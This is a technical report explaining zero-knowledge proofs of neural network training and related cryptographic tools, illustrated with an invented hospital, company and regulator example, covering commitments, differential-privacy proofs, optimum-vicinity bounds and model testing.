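# Zero-knowledge proofs of neural network training, alone and combined with homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation

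## The parties, the promises and the cryptographic tools

A zero-knowledge proof of training is cryptographic evidence that a machine-learning model came from a stated procedure run on a fixed set of data. The party that trained the model, the trainer, uses it to convince an outsider, the verifier, who sees neither the data nor the finished model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes proofs of training from proofs of testing, which certify a reported score, and proofs of inference, which certify a single answer from a given model.

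Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, trace the interest in such proofs to a conflict between rules that call for transparency and audits, such as the European Union's AI Act, and developers' wish to keep their models and data private. Garg, Goel and colleagues, in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*, describe two cases where an owner would want to prove how a model was made without handing it over. A lender may be accused of skipping the steps meant to keep its credit model fair, or a firm may be accused of copying a rival's model.

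The rest of this report uses an invented example. A hospital group holds patient records containing laboratory values, measurements from scans and each patient's eventual diagnosis. A company uses the records to train a neural network that predicts the diagnosis. A regulator must approve the network before any ward uses it, and will do so only if the company followed its declared training procedure, using exactly these records, the declared network design and the declared number of passes through the data. The law forbids the hospital group to show the regulator the records, and the company refuses to show the network because it regards it as its main asset. For now, the hospital group trusts the company with the records, but later versions of the example drop this assumption.

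### One training step

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights, and training is the process of adjusting them. In mini-batch gradient descent the trainer shuffles the records, deals them into batches of size $B$, and changes the weights a little after each batch:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch } t} \nabla \ell(w_{t-1};\, x_i, y_i)$$

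$x_i$ stands for the measurements of patient $i$ and $y_i$ for the diagnosis. The loss $\ell$ measures how far the prediction is from the diagnosis, its gradient $\nabla\ell$ gives the direction in which the loss grows fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. When the batches run out, the trainer can reshuffle the records and start another pass.

For logistic regression, the one-layer model that Garg and colleagues treat, the gradient has a simple form. With the batch's measurements as the rows of a matrix $X$,

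$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \frac{\eta}{B}\, X^{\top}\big(f(Xw_{t-1}) - y\big)$$

where $f$ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. They replace the usual smooth curve with three straight pieces: 0 for scores below −1/2, the score plus 1/2 in the middle, and 1 from 1/2 upwards.

Suppose a batch has two patients. The first has measurements (1, 2) and is ill, so $y = 1$; the second has (2, 0) and is healthy, so $y = 0$. The weights start at (0.1, 0) and the learning rate is 0.2. The scores are 0.1 and 0.2. Adding 0.5 to each gives predictions of 0.6 and 0.7, with errors of −0.4 and 0.7. Multiplying each patient's measurements by the error and adding the results gives a gradient of (1.0, −0.8). The learning rate divided by the batch size is 0.1, so subtracting a tenth of the gradient changes the weights to (0, 0.08). The new predictions are 0.66 and 0.5, both closer to the correct values of $y$.

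A diagnostic network stacks many layers, so the trainer needs a forward pass to compute the prediction and a backward pass to share out the blame for the error. With $a_0 = x$ and a weight matrix $W_k$ for each layer $k$:

$$z_k = W_k a_{k-1}, \qquad a_k = f(z_k), \qquad \delta_k = (W_{k+1}^{\top}\delta_{k+1}) \odot f'(z_k)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entrywise multiplication, and the recursion for $\delta$ runs backwards from the error at the output. The update then subtracts $\eta/B$ times the sum of $\delta_k a_{k-1}^{\top}$ over the batch from each $W_k$.

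To check the two-patient step by hand, the regulator would need to confirm that both rows came from the agreed records and that the agreed shuffle put them in this batch. It would also need to confirm that the starting weights were the ones the previous step ended with, since otherwise the company could splice in weights from somewhere else. It would then check the products, the piece of $f$ chosen for each score, the errors, the gradient, the learning rate and the subtraction, and repeat the whole process for every batch in the run. None of these checks is difficult, but each requires the records, the weights or both.

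### What a proof has to guarantee

To check the company's claims, the regulator first needs a *commitment* to the data, which is a short value that someone computes from the data and hands over or publishes. It must be *hiding*, so that nobody can learn the data from it, and *binding*, so that its maker cannot later match it to different data. If the hospital group publishes a commitment to its records in January and the company drops some inconvenient records in March, the reduced set will not match the commitment.

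A proof then concerns a statement about public values, and the *witness* is the private input that makes the statement true. ZKProof (2022), an open effort to standardise these techniques, gives the example of a shopper who proves that she is an adult. Her witness is her birthdate and an authority's signature on it. In an example from NIST, the American standards agency, the statement is that a public number $N$ is a valid RSA signing key, and the witness is the pair of secret primes whose product is $N$. In the hospital case, the public part consists of the commitments and the declared procedure (the next section discusses its exact wording). The witness is everything else: the records, the weights, the random choices and every intermediate number, including the 0.6 and 0.7 above.

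A proof system must be complete and sound, and those relevant here must also be zero-knowledge. *Completeness* means that an honest prover with a valid witness convinces the verifier, so a company that did everything as declared gets its proof accepted. *Soundness* means that a prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, such as a claim of ten passes through the data when the company made nine. Cryptographers call a proof system an *argument* when its soundness holds only against cheating provers with realistic computing power. ZKProof, Balan and colleagues, and most people in the field use "proof" to cover arguments too.

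*Zero knowledge* means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. After checking it, the regulator knows no more about any patient's blood pressure than before. ZKProof defines this formally through a game in which an attacker interacts with either a real prover or a simulator, a program that never had the witness, and must guess which. If no realistic attacker can do noticeably better than chance, a real proof cannot contain anything useful about the witness, because a program without the witness could have produced something that looks the same. A cheating prover cannot use the simulator to forge proofs, because the simulator needs a privilege that no real prover has, such as generating the system's public parameters itself and keeping a trapdoor to them. Zero knowledge does not hide the statement itself, so if the declared procedure names the network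 design and the number of steps, the regulator knows both.

Different data sets can share the same commitment, because there are far more possible data sets than short values to commit to them. The claim that *some* records match the commitment and lead to the committed weights could therefore be true even if nobody has ever seen such records. Balan and colleagues illustrate this with the hash function SHA-256, which turns any input into 256 bits. At least two of the possible 257-bit inputs must share an output, and anyone can prove this by counting, without being able to name such a pair. The regulator therefore wants a *proof of knowledge*, which establishes that the company actually has a witness.

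Proof systems do their arithmetic in a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division (except by zero) always give an exact result in the set. In the integers modulo 7, for instance, 5 + 4 = 2 and 3 × 5 = 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. The prover writes the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a network of additions and multiplications over the field, and claims to know inputs for which the circuit produces the required outputs.

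A proof is *succinct* if it is much shorter and much faster to check than the computation it covers, so the regulator could use a laptop to check a training run that needed a hall full of machines. A *SNARK* is a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge. "Non-interactive" means that the prover sends one message and the verifier never has to reply, so the company could attach the proof to its application as a single file. A *zk-SNARK* is also zero-knowledge. Some SNARKs need a setup in which someone generates public parameters from secret random numbers. Anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs, so the company should not run the setup alone. Systems that need no such trusted setup are called *transparent*.

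### From a conversation to a single message

Cryptographers usually design a proof first as a conversation. The prover sends a message and the verifier replies with a random number, called the challenge, for some number of rounds. For example, working modulo 7, suppose the company has committed to two results and claims that their errors, $d_1$ and $d_2$, are both zero. The regulator draws a random $r$ and checks only whether $d_1 + r\,d_2$ is zero. If the errors are really 1 and 2, the sum is zero only when $r = 3$, so the company passes the check one time in seven. In a sufficiently large field, the chance is negligible. The company must commit before it learns $r$, because if it knew that $r$ would be 3, it could choose errors that cancel.

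The Fiat-Shamir transformation removes the need for the verifier to send challenges, provided they are only random numbers. The prover computes each challenge itself by hashing what it has sent so far, and puts all its messages into one string. The verifier recomputes the challenges from that string and makes the same checks as before. Orrù (2026), in *Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, a draft specification for the internet's standards community, warns that the step is notoriously easy to get wrong. *zkComposer* (2026), a paper on proofs for machine learning, gives the main rule, which is that the hash for each challenge must cover every earlier message from the prover. If the company could leave its commitment to the two results out of the hash, it could compute $r$ first and pick the errors afterwards.

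Even for a correct implementation, the security argument assumes that the hash function gives perfectly random answers, whereas a real hash function is a fixed program. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov used this gap to attack arguments based on GKR, a protocol for layered circuits that is popular for neural networks. According to *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026), they can construct, for any hash function, a circuit for which the verifier accepts a proof of a false statement. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, finds the result exciting as theory but the situations highly contrived, and expects no practical attacks from it. That seems right for ordinary training circuits, which nobody builds around a hash function. The attack is still a reason for the regulator to specify the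 circuit, or at least inspect it, rather than accept whatever program the company supplies.

A single message also lets the company make one proof that anyone can verify, if checking it takes only public information. The hospital group and a foreign regulator can then use the same file.

### Computing on data that nobody shows

Homomorphic encryption hides data from the party that computes on them. NIST's *Fully-Homomorphic Encryption (FHE)* defines it by adding a third operation, Eval, to the usual encryption and decryption, such that if $c = \text{Enc}(m)$, then $\text{Dec}(\text{Eval}(c, f)) = f(m)$. The hospital group could encrypt its records, keep the key and send the company only the ciphertexts. The company would compute on them (a later section explains how training fits into this form) and return a result that only the hospital group could read. The hospital group would therefore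 end up with the weights, and the company might object to that. The scheme is also designed to let anyone turn an encryption of $m$ into a valid encryption of $f(m)$, for any $f$ that it supports. The hospital group therefore cannot tell from a ciphertext which $f$ the company applied, or whether the company skipped half the training steps.

Secure multi-party computation hides each participant's input from the other participants. It suits the group's hospitals if they may not show their records even to one another. Many protocols use secret sharing, in which an owner splits a value into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. For example, working modulo 7, one hospital splits its value 5 into 6 and 6, and another splits its value 4 into 1 and 3. The first server receives 6 and 1, and the second receives 6 and 3. Each server adds its pieces, giving 0 and 2, and adding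 these results gives 2, the sum of 5 and 4 modulo 7. Multiplication is harder, and joint training, which needs a great deal of it, has its own section. The inputs stay private only if few enough participants collude; here, the two servers could recover both values by combining their pieces. Garg and colleagues define privacy separately from robustness, the guarantee that corrupt participants who depart from the protocol cannot force a false result, and a protocol may offer privacy without robustness.

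### Three promises

"Private and verifiable" training can refer to any of three promises. The first is that the computation was correct, which protects the regulator against the company. The second is that the verifier learns nothing, which protects the records and the weights against the regulator. The third is that the party doing the computing learns nothing, which protects the hospital group against the company.

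| Tool, used alone | The computation was correct | The verifier learns nothing else | The computing party learns nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succinct proof without zero knowledge | Yes | No | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | Yes | No |
| Homomorphic encryption | No | No proof to check | Yes, without the key |
| Secure multi-party computation | Only for participants, and only in protocols that withstand cheating | No proof to check | Yes, unless too many collude |

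Participants in a robust multi-party computation protocol can rely on the correctness of the result because they took part and know that enough of the others were honest. The regulator did not take part, so it cannot rely on the result for the same reason. Peng and colleagues argue more generally that such guarantees are specific to the protocol and that an arbitrary third party usually has no short proof to check.

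A zero-knowledge proof does not hide the records from the company, which has to feed the witness, including every patient's row, into the proving program. Zero knowledge limits only what the regulator can learn from the finished proof. Hiring someone else to do the proving doesn't help, because the hired prover ordinarily needs the witness too. To keep its records from the company, the hospital group has to change what the company holds. It can send ciphertexts and demand a proof that the company carried out the agreed operations on them, or it can split the records into shares held by several parties, who then have to produce the proof together.

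## Choosing what to prove: the procedure, a property or the result

Before anyone builds a proof, the company and the regulator have to agree on exactly what it will prove. The proof can cover the whole training run, one property of the run (such as its protection of individual patients), or the finished network. This choice strongly affects how much computation the proof requires and determines what a dishonest company could still do undetected.

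### The whole procedure

Garg and colleagues begin with a public learning algorithm, written Train here, that turns data and random choices into a model. Its description includes the network design, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of steps. They define a proof of training through three programs. Commit produces a commitment $c_D$ to the data and the random choices. Prove carries out the training and outputs the model, a commitment $c_M$ to it and a proof. Verify takes the two commitments and the proof, and accepts or rejects. As a relation between public values and a secret witness, the statement is

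$$R = \Big\{ \big( (c_D, c_M, \text{Train}),\ (\text{data}, \text{rand}, \text{model}, s, s') \big) \Big\}$$

where the following equations all hold:

$$c_D = \text{Commit}(\text{data}, \text{rand}; s), \qquad c_M = \text{Commit}(\text{model}; s'), \qquad \text{model} = \text{Train}(\text{data}, \text{rand})$$

The regulator sees the values in the first inner bracket. The second contains the witness, in which $s$ and $s'$ are the random numbers that make the commitments hiding. The last equation requires the model to be exactly what Train produces from these data and random choices. In the two-patient training step worked out earlier, the weights (0, 0.08) satisfy it but (0, 0.081) do not, even though the difference is too small for a doctor to notice.

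The definition requires the proof to be much shorter than the training computation, but it lets the verifier's work grow as fast as the training time, so a proof can qualify without being succinct. Garg and colleagues also assume that whoever commits to the data does so honestly. This is reasonable in the hospital example, because the hospital group commits to the records. If the company had gathered the records itself, it could have committed to invented records and trained on them correctly.

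Once the commitments exist, the regulator can use them for further checks, such as demanding a proof that a particular diagnosis came from the network committed to in $c_M$. Without such checks, the company could get one network approved and deploy another in hospitals.

A network can be bad even if the proof of its training is valid. The relation sets no condition on the quality of the records, so the company could still produce the proof if the hospitals had entered the wrong diagnosis for a tenth of their patients. It also sets no condition on the network's behaviour, which might be accurate on average and dangerous for children. Finally, the relation covers only one run, so the company could train the network a thousand times with different shuffles, keep the version whose errors suit it and produce a valid proof of that run. Tan, Gascón and colleagues tried this in *Founding Zero-Knowledge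 Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* and found it effective. The next section describes their experiment and the possible remedies.

### One property of the training

The hospital group may have a narrower worry. A network can memorise parts of its training data, and someone with access to the network might then work out whether a particular patient was in the records. Differential privacy is the standard guarantee against this. A randomised training procedure $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one patient, and any set $S$ of possible results,

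$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.55$, one patient's record can make no result more than about 1.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance $\delta$.

The usual way to achieve this is to change the training step in two places. The trainer first shortens, or *clips*, each patient's gradient $g_i$ so that its length is at most $C$. It then adds random noise to the sum. In the form that *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives,

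$$\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|g_i\|_2}\right), \qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_i \bar g_i + z\right), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)$$

The noise multiplier $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise relative to the largest contribution that any patient can make.

In the two-patient example, the first patient's gradient was (−0.4, −0.8) (length about 0.89) and the second's was (1.4, 0) (length 1.4). If $C = 1$, the first gradient is unchanged and the second shrinks to (1, 0), so the sum changes from (1.0, −0.8) to (0.6, −0.8). With $\sigma = 1.1$, the noise on each coordinate typically has a size of about 1.1, which is larger than either coordinate of the sum. In a batch of thousands of patients, the sum can be far larger while the noise stays the same size, so the network can still learn.

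An outsider who has only the finished model cannot confirm that the company did any of this. Auditors can attack the model and see how much leaks, but a better attack might reveal more, so they only get a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. *Confidential-DPproof* (Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which attacks gave a lower bound of 1.6 and the theoretical upper bound was 8. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prediction service that returns its training data if a query contains a message with a valid digital signature, and otherwise answers normally. If the signature scheme is secure, no realistic auditor without the signing key can trigger this behaviour, so testing from the outside cannot establish any differential-privacy guarantee.

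The alternative is to prove that the company followed the noisy procedure. In Confidential-DPproof, the company announces its target $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, agrees on the training settings with the auditor and commits to its data. It then proves that at every step it formed the batch correctly, computed and clipped each gradient, added the right noise and updated the weights. Neither side should choose the noise, because the company might pick small values and the auditor could subtract any noise it knew. Each side therefore contributes a random number, and the company combines the two into a secret seed that neither side controls.

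Shamsabadi and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They reached 91% accuracy with a certified $\varepsilon$ of 0.55 and $\delta$ of $10^{-5}$, in about 100 hours. The certificate has a gap, which they acknowledge, because their circuit shuffles the data and splits them into batches, whereas the calculation of $\varepsilon$ assumes a slightly different way of drawing batches. The proof also does not cover the correctness of the calculation itself. A regulator would have to check that separately, and could do so because the calculation's settings are all public.

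Two years later, Abdolmaleki, Asadi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriDP*, extended the approach to deeper networks and to proofs that anyone can check. They prove each batch separately and merge the proofs as they go, so the final proof stays at about 4 kilobytes and takes around 5 milliseconds to check. On a single processor core, proving 20 batches took 53 seconds for a network with about 100,000 weights and 86 minutes for their largest network, ResNet18, which has 11.2 million. At the reported rate of at least 8.3 seconds per image for ResNet18, one pass over the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 would take at least 4.8 days, and training normally needs many passes. *VeriDP* identifies memory as the bottleneck for larger networks.

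VeriDP's formal definition of the statement it proves adds the noise after dividing the gradients by the batch size, whereas the formula above adds it before. In a batch of 32 records, this makes the noise 32 times as large for the same $\sigma$, which is safe for the patients but reduces accuracy. The definition also lists the final weights among the public values, although VeriDP elsewhere says it hides the model's parameters, as the company in the hospital example would want. VeriDP also describes the privacy calculation as part of the proof, but its discussion of limitations says that the proof does not certify this calculation.

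Both systems prove every training step, so the work grows with the length of the training. Bell and colleagues avoid this when the loss is *convex*, or roughly bowl-shaped. Formally, a straight line between any two points on the graph of a convex loss never passes below the graph. Any local minimum of such a loss is therefore a global one.

Their trainer divides $n$ records into parts containing a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. For each part, it looks for weights that make the loss small, with a penalty for moving away from the previous part's weights, and then adds noise to the result. Because of the penalty, a form of *regularization*, changing one patient's record can move the minimum only a little, and the noise is large enough to hide that movement.

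For each minimum, the trainer only has to prove that the gradient at the chosen point is very small, because the gradient of a convex function is zero at its minimum. The verifier does not need to know how the trainer found the point. The proof takes $n$ gradients in total, one per record, while the best known training methods for the general convex problem can need on the order of $n^{1.5}$. For 10,000 records, that is 10,000 gradients to verify and roughly a million to train. The number of noise vectors grows with the logarithm of $n$, so 60,000 records need only 16.

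Bell and colleagues tested this on logistic regression with a data set the size of MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 handwritten digits. Verification took 3 hours on a laptop, compared with about 100 hours for the approach of *Confidential-DPproof*. Despite the paper's title, with the software they tested, only a verifier who takes part in the protocol can check the proof. Their theory allows public checking if there is a trusted source of public randomness. The larger limitation is that the method requires a convex loss, which rules out the hospital's many-layered network. The company could still use the method if it kept the early layers fixed and trained only a final logistic layer, but the guarantee would then cover only the records used to train that layer.

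### The finished model

Checking a minimum instead of the route to it also works when nobody has asked for differential privacy. Tan and colleagues propose to prove that the company's weights $w$ are close to the best possible weights $w^*$ for the committed data. They call this *optimum vicinity*. For a chosen radius $r$, it requires

$$\|w - w^*\|_2 \le r$$

Nobody knows $w^*$ exactly, because trainers stop when a model is good enough, and the exact optimum may not be representable in a computer's finite precision. Tan and colleagues instead bound the distance using the gradient at $w$, which the company can compute.

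Suppose the loss $L$ consists of a convex part plus the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|_2^2$, which discourages large weights. Such a loss curves upwards at least as fast as the penalty does. In formal terms it is *strongly convex*, so for any two sets of weights $u$ and $v$,

$$L(v) \ge L(u) + \nabla L(u)^{\top}(v-u) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|v-u\|_2^2$$

Apply this once from $w$ to $w^*$ and once from $w^*$ to $w$, where the gradient at the starting point is zero:

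$$L(w^*) \ge L(w) + \nabla L(w)^{\top}(w^*-w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w^*\|_2^2$$

$$L(w) \ge L(w^*) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w-w^*\|_2^2$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the losses and leaves

$$\lambda\|w-w^*\|_2^2 \le \nabla L(w)^{\top}(w-w^*) \le \|\nabla L(w)\|_2\,\|w-w^*\|_2$$

The last step holds because the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Dividing by $\lambda$ and by the distance gives the bound:

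$$\|w-w^*\|_2 \le \frac{\|\nabla L(w)\|_2}{\lambda}$$

If the gradient has a length of 0.001 and $\lambda = 0.25$, the weights are at most 0.004 from the optimum. In ordinary logistic regression, changing the weights changes a patient's predicted probability by at most a quarter of the length of the patient's measurement vector times the size of the change in the weights. For a vector of length 5, a distance of 0.004 can therefore change the probability by at most 0.005.

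A proof system must use rounded numbers, and rounding could make the gradient look smaller than it is. Tan and colleagues therefore compute upper and lower limits for every intermediate value, so rounding can loosen the bound but never make it false. In their experiments with five data sets, this added about 0.001 to the proved distance.

The circuit needs to check only the gradient at the final weights, so its size does not depend on the number of training iterations. It was up to 246 times smaller than a circuit for the whole training process when working on single bits, but only up to 5 times smaller when working on field elements, as the finite-field proof systems introduced earlier do.

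The statement does not include the random choices made in training, so the company gains less from training many times and keeping a favourite. Every version it might choose has to lie within the same small distance of the same optimum. That distance depends on $\lambda$, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ the same gradient would allow a distance of 0.1. A larger $\lambda$ tightens the bound but also pulls the optimum towards zero, so the regulator has to agree that the penalised optimum is the model it wants.

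#### Why deep networks are different

The derivation fails for an ordinary deep network. The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, so that the prediction is $w_1 w_2 x$. Train it on a single case with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, and include the same penalty with $\lambda = 0.25$:

$$L(w_1, w_2) = (w_1 w_2 - 1)^2 + 0.125\,(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

At (0, 0) the gradient is zero, so the bound would put these weights exactly at the optimum. But the loss there is 1, while it is only 0.23 at about (0.94, 0.94) and (−0.94, −0.94), each about 1.3 away. Larger networks also usually have no single $w^*$ to be close to, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, leaves every prediction unchanged.

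Tan and colleagues note that convex formulations exist for many kinds of model, including two-layer networks and some regularized convolutional networks and transformers. However, these formulations require special conditions that a company training a deep network in the usual way would not automatically meet. The experiments cover logistic regression and support vector machines, both simple classifiers. Optimum vicinity is therefore a strong option for simple models and for a last layer trained on top of fixed ones, but not yet for the hospital's network.

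#### Testing weights that can no longer change

For a network without a known optimum, the company can prove how well the finished model performs. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, do this for large language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Their protocol from October 2026 works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a loss function and a range of acceptable values. The trainer turns the network design and the loss into a public circuit.
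2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses test sequences and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the committed model on these sequences, commits to the values inside each layer and reports the loss.
5. Working back from the output, the trainer proves that each layer's values follow from the layer before and from the committed weights.
6. The auditor checks that the layers fit together and that the claims match the commitments. If the loss is also in the agreed range, the auditor accepts.

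The usual loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its loss is about 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08. A better model that gives them 0.8 and 0.5 has a loss of about 0.92. The auditor can instead choose another measure, such as the difference in loss between two groups of people or the loss on a single text. A very low loss on a text can be a sign that the model has memorised it.

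The trainer must commit before seeing the test sequences, because a trainer who saw them first could train on them. The trainer knows the sequences after the audit, so a later version of the model needs new ones.

Liang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adapting a model to biomedical text lowered its loss on unseen biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor who set the limit at 1.1 would accept the adapted model and reject the original. For a new task, the auditor needs examples to find out which values are normal before setting the acceptable range.

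For sequences of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights of the smaller models takes another 138 to 206 seconds, but the trainer has to do this only once per model. The auditor's check takes less than half a second.

These times are only for the covered operators, the main mathematical operations in the network. Liang and colleagues timed each operation separately on synthetic arrays of the right size, then added up the results, weighted by how often each model uses the operation. They interpolated some of the times across model sizes. The totals are good evidence that a test of this kind is practical, but Liang and colleagues did not time a complete proof for a real trained model. A sequence of 512 tokens is only a few hundred words, and a serious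 audit would need many such sequences.

### Is a test a proof of training?

The statement that *zkLLMPoT* proves does not include the training data, although the paper has "proof of training" in its name. The company could have trained on records it had no right to use instead of the hospital group's, and a good enough model would still pass the test. Nor would the proof help a firm accused of copying a rival's model, because a thief can commit to stolen weights and pass every test. Liang and colleagues contrast their statement with that of Garg and colleagues, and warn against reading a certificate as a guarantee of where a model came from.

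*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) classifies the system as a training audit, separate from proofs that the trainer carried out each update. It also describes an attack on proofs of inference in which a provider keeps the declared network design but chooses weights that reduce it to a much smaller model, and the proof still verifies. The same would be possible here because the trainer can commit to any weights, so an auditor cannot conclude from a model's declared size that anyone trained a model that large.

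There is also a reasonable case for proving the result instead of the procedure. Developers usually judge training by the loss on unseen data. Tan and colleagues argue that a proof of the procedure means less than it seems to when the trainer can choose the random seed. A regulator might well prefer a network that passes a test on data the trainer couldn't see in advance to one that came from a faultless run of a poor procedure. Proving a test result also takes the same amount of work however long the training took.

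These arguments are more convincing for optimum vicinity than for zkLLMPoT. In Tan and colleagues' statement, the committed records determine the loss function and therefore the optimum. Weights close to that optimum are nearly the ones that honest training on those records would have produced, so how the company found them hardly matters. A proof of this closeness can reasonably be called a proof of training in a slightly wider sense. zkLLMPoT has no such link to the records and fits better into the category that Peng and colleagues call proofs of testing.

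Differential privacy is a property of the random training procedure, so a proof about the weights alone cannot establish it. The same weights could come from a run with noise or from one without it. An exact optimum would pass the test of Tan and colleagues perfectly, but it contains no noise.

The regulator can combine statements as long as they refer to the same commitments. In the hospital example, it asked about particular records and a particular number of passes, so it needs the statement of Garg and colleagues. It could then add an exam on the network committed to in $c_M$, because a correct training run does not guarantee a good network.

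| Statement | What a regulator may conclude | What remains possible despite a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| The company ran the declared procedure on the committed data (Garg and colleagues) | The committed network is the exact output of that procedure | The records contain errors, the network is unsafe, or the company discarded other runs |
| The company clipped the gradients and added noise at every step (Shamsabadi and colleagues; Abdolmaleki and colleagues) | Each patient had a limited influence on the network, provided that the separate calculation of $\varepsilon$ is right | The network is inaccurate, or another model trained on the same records leaks them |
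| The company found an approximate minimum for each part of the data and added noise (Bell and colleagues) | Each patient had a limited influence on a model with a convex loss | The model is inaccurate or unfair, or the records contain errors |
| The weights are close to the optimum for the committed data (Tan and colleagues) | The model is nearly the best one for those data and that convex loss | The records or the loss are badly chosen, or the model reveals individual patients |
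| The committed model reaches a certain loss on the auditor's sequences (Liang and colleagues) | The model performs as reported on tests that the company had not seen when it committed | The company trained on forbidden data or copied the model, or the model fails on other inputs |

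## Fixing the data, weights and random choices in advance

A valid proof of training shows only that certain inputs lead to a certain network. If the company can still choose one of those inputs after seeing the result, it can often get the network it wants while following the declared procedure exactly. So before training, it has to give up control over the records, the starting weights, the network design, the settings (such as learning rate, batch size and number of steps), the order of the batches and every other random choice.

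A company that could choose any starting weights could take a rival's finished network, declare a tiny learning rate and prove every step of training that barely changes it. If it could choose the number of steps afterwards, it could stop at whichever step gave the errors it preferred. If it could choose the records, it could leave out the patients its network gets wrong.

The order of the batches also affects the trained model. Suppose the two patients from the earlier example are in separate batches, with the same starting weights (0.1, 0) and learning rate 0.2. Training on the ill patient first gives final weights of (−0.164, 0.16), while training on the healthy patient first gives (−0.044, 0.272). For a new patient with measurements (1, 1), the predicted probability of illness is 0.496 in the first case and 0.728 in the second, so the order alone changes the diagnosis.

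Much of this can be public. The declared procedure can name the design and settings, and a published pre-trained network can supply the starting weights. The records, however, need a commitment. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes committing to a manifest that also covers the data's sources, preprocessing, licences and usage quotas.

### One short value for many records

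The usual way to commit to a large data set is a *Merkle tree*. It needs a hash function $H$ for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Suppose the hospital group has four records, $R_1$ to $R_4$, and draws a random number, or *salt*, $s_i$ for each. It computes

$$h_i = H(s_i, R_i), \qquad h_{12} = H(h_1, h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3, h_4), \qquad \text{root} = H(h_{12}, h_{34})$$

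and publishes only the root. To prove that $R_3$ is in the set, the prover supplies $R_3$, $s_3$, $h_4$ and $h_{12}$. The verifier computes $h_3$ from the record and its salt, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$, and compares the result with the published root. A false record could pass only if two different inputs to $H$ gave the same output somewhere along the way. For a million records, the prover needs to supply only 20 neighbouring hashes.

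In a zero-knowledge proof, the record, the salt and the neighbouring hashes are part of the witness, and the circuit does the hashing. The regulator learns that a row in the batch came from the committed records, but doesn't see the row. The path through the tree also fixes the record's position, so the circuit can check that the agreed shuffle assigned this record to this batch. The salts protect records with few possible values. Without them, anyone who saw $h_4$ could hash every plausible combination of age, sex and diagnosis until one matched.

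### Genuine records and lawful records

The root of a tree built from invented patient records looks like any other root. To show that data are genuine, someone has to vouch for them at the source, usually with a digital signature. Balan and colleagues describe C2PA, an industry standard under which a camera signs each photograph it takes. Cropping or resizing the photograph breaks the link to the camera's signature. Editing software can sign the new version, but everyone has to trust the software. The hospital group would have the same problem, because a scanner could sign a scan, but the company trains on measurements taken from it.

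*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes another option, spot checks in which the owner first commits to the data and a public random value, unknown until then, selects the private records to reveal. An inspector who may lawfully see patient files could compare 300 records chosen this way with the originals. If 1% of all records were false, the inspector would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

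Neither method shows that the company has the right to use the records. A stolen copy of a record has the same content as a licensed copy, so a commitment to it is equally valid. Committing to a licence stops the company from later changing its claim about its rights, but the claim may still be false.

*Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, addresses this problem for a bank that suspects a financial technology company of training on its customer records. Before training, the bank publishes a commitment to its set of authorized records, and the company publishes a short commitment to each training record. These record commitments contain no salt, so the same record gives the same value whoever computes it. The bank then proves to an auditor whether each of the company's values is in its set, without revealing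 anything else about the set.

The bank looks for matches to detect theft. The hospital group could instead list the patients who consented, and the regulator would then want every training record to match. In either case the match has to be exact. If a thief rounded every income to the nearest hundred before training, the auditor would find no overlap. Sharma acknowledges that the missing salts also let outsiders test guesses about simple records.

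The thesis combines this matching with a proof of each training step for linear and logistic regression. While working on it, Sharma found and repaired a hole in the linear-regression verifier. The company commits to a list of errors, one per record, and proves that it computed the gradient from them, but the verifier did not check that the errors were really the predictions minus the committed labels. In linear regression the prediction is the score itself, so our two patients have predictions of 0.1 and 0.2 and errors of −0.9 and 0.2. The company could have committed to errors of 0 and 0 and proved that the gradient was zero. The repaired verifier compares both sides at a random point $r$. For two records with predictions $p_i$, labels $y_i$ and claimed errors $e_i$, this means checking that

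$$(1-r)\,e_1 + r\,e_2 = (1-r)(p_1 - y_1) + r\,(p_2 - y_2)$$

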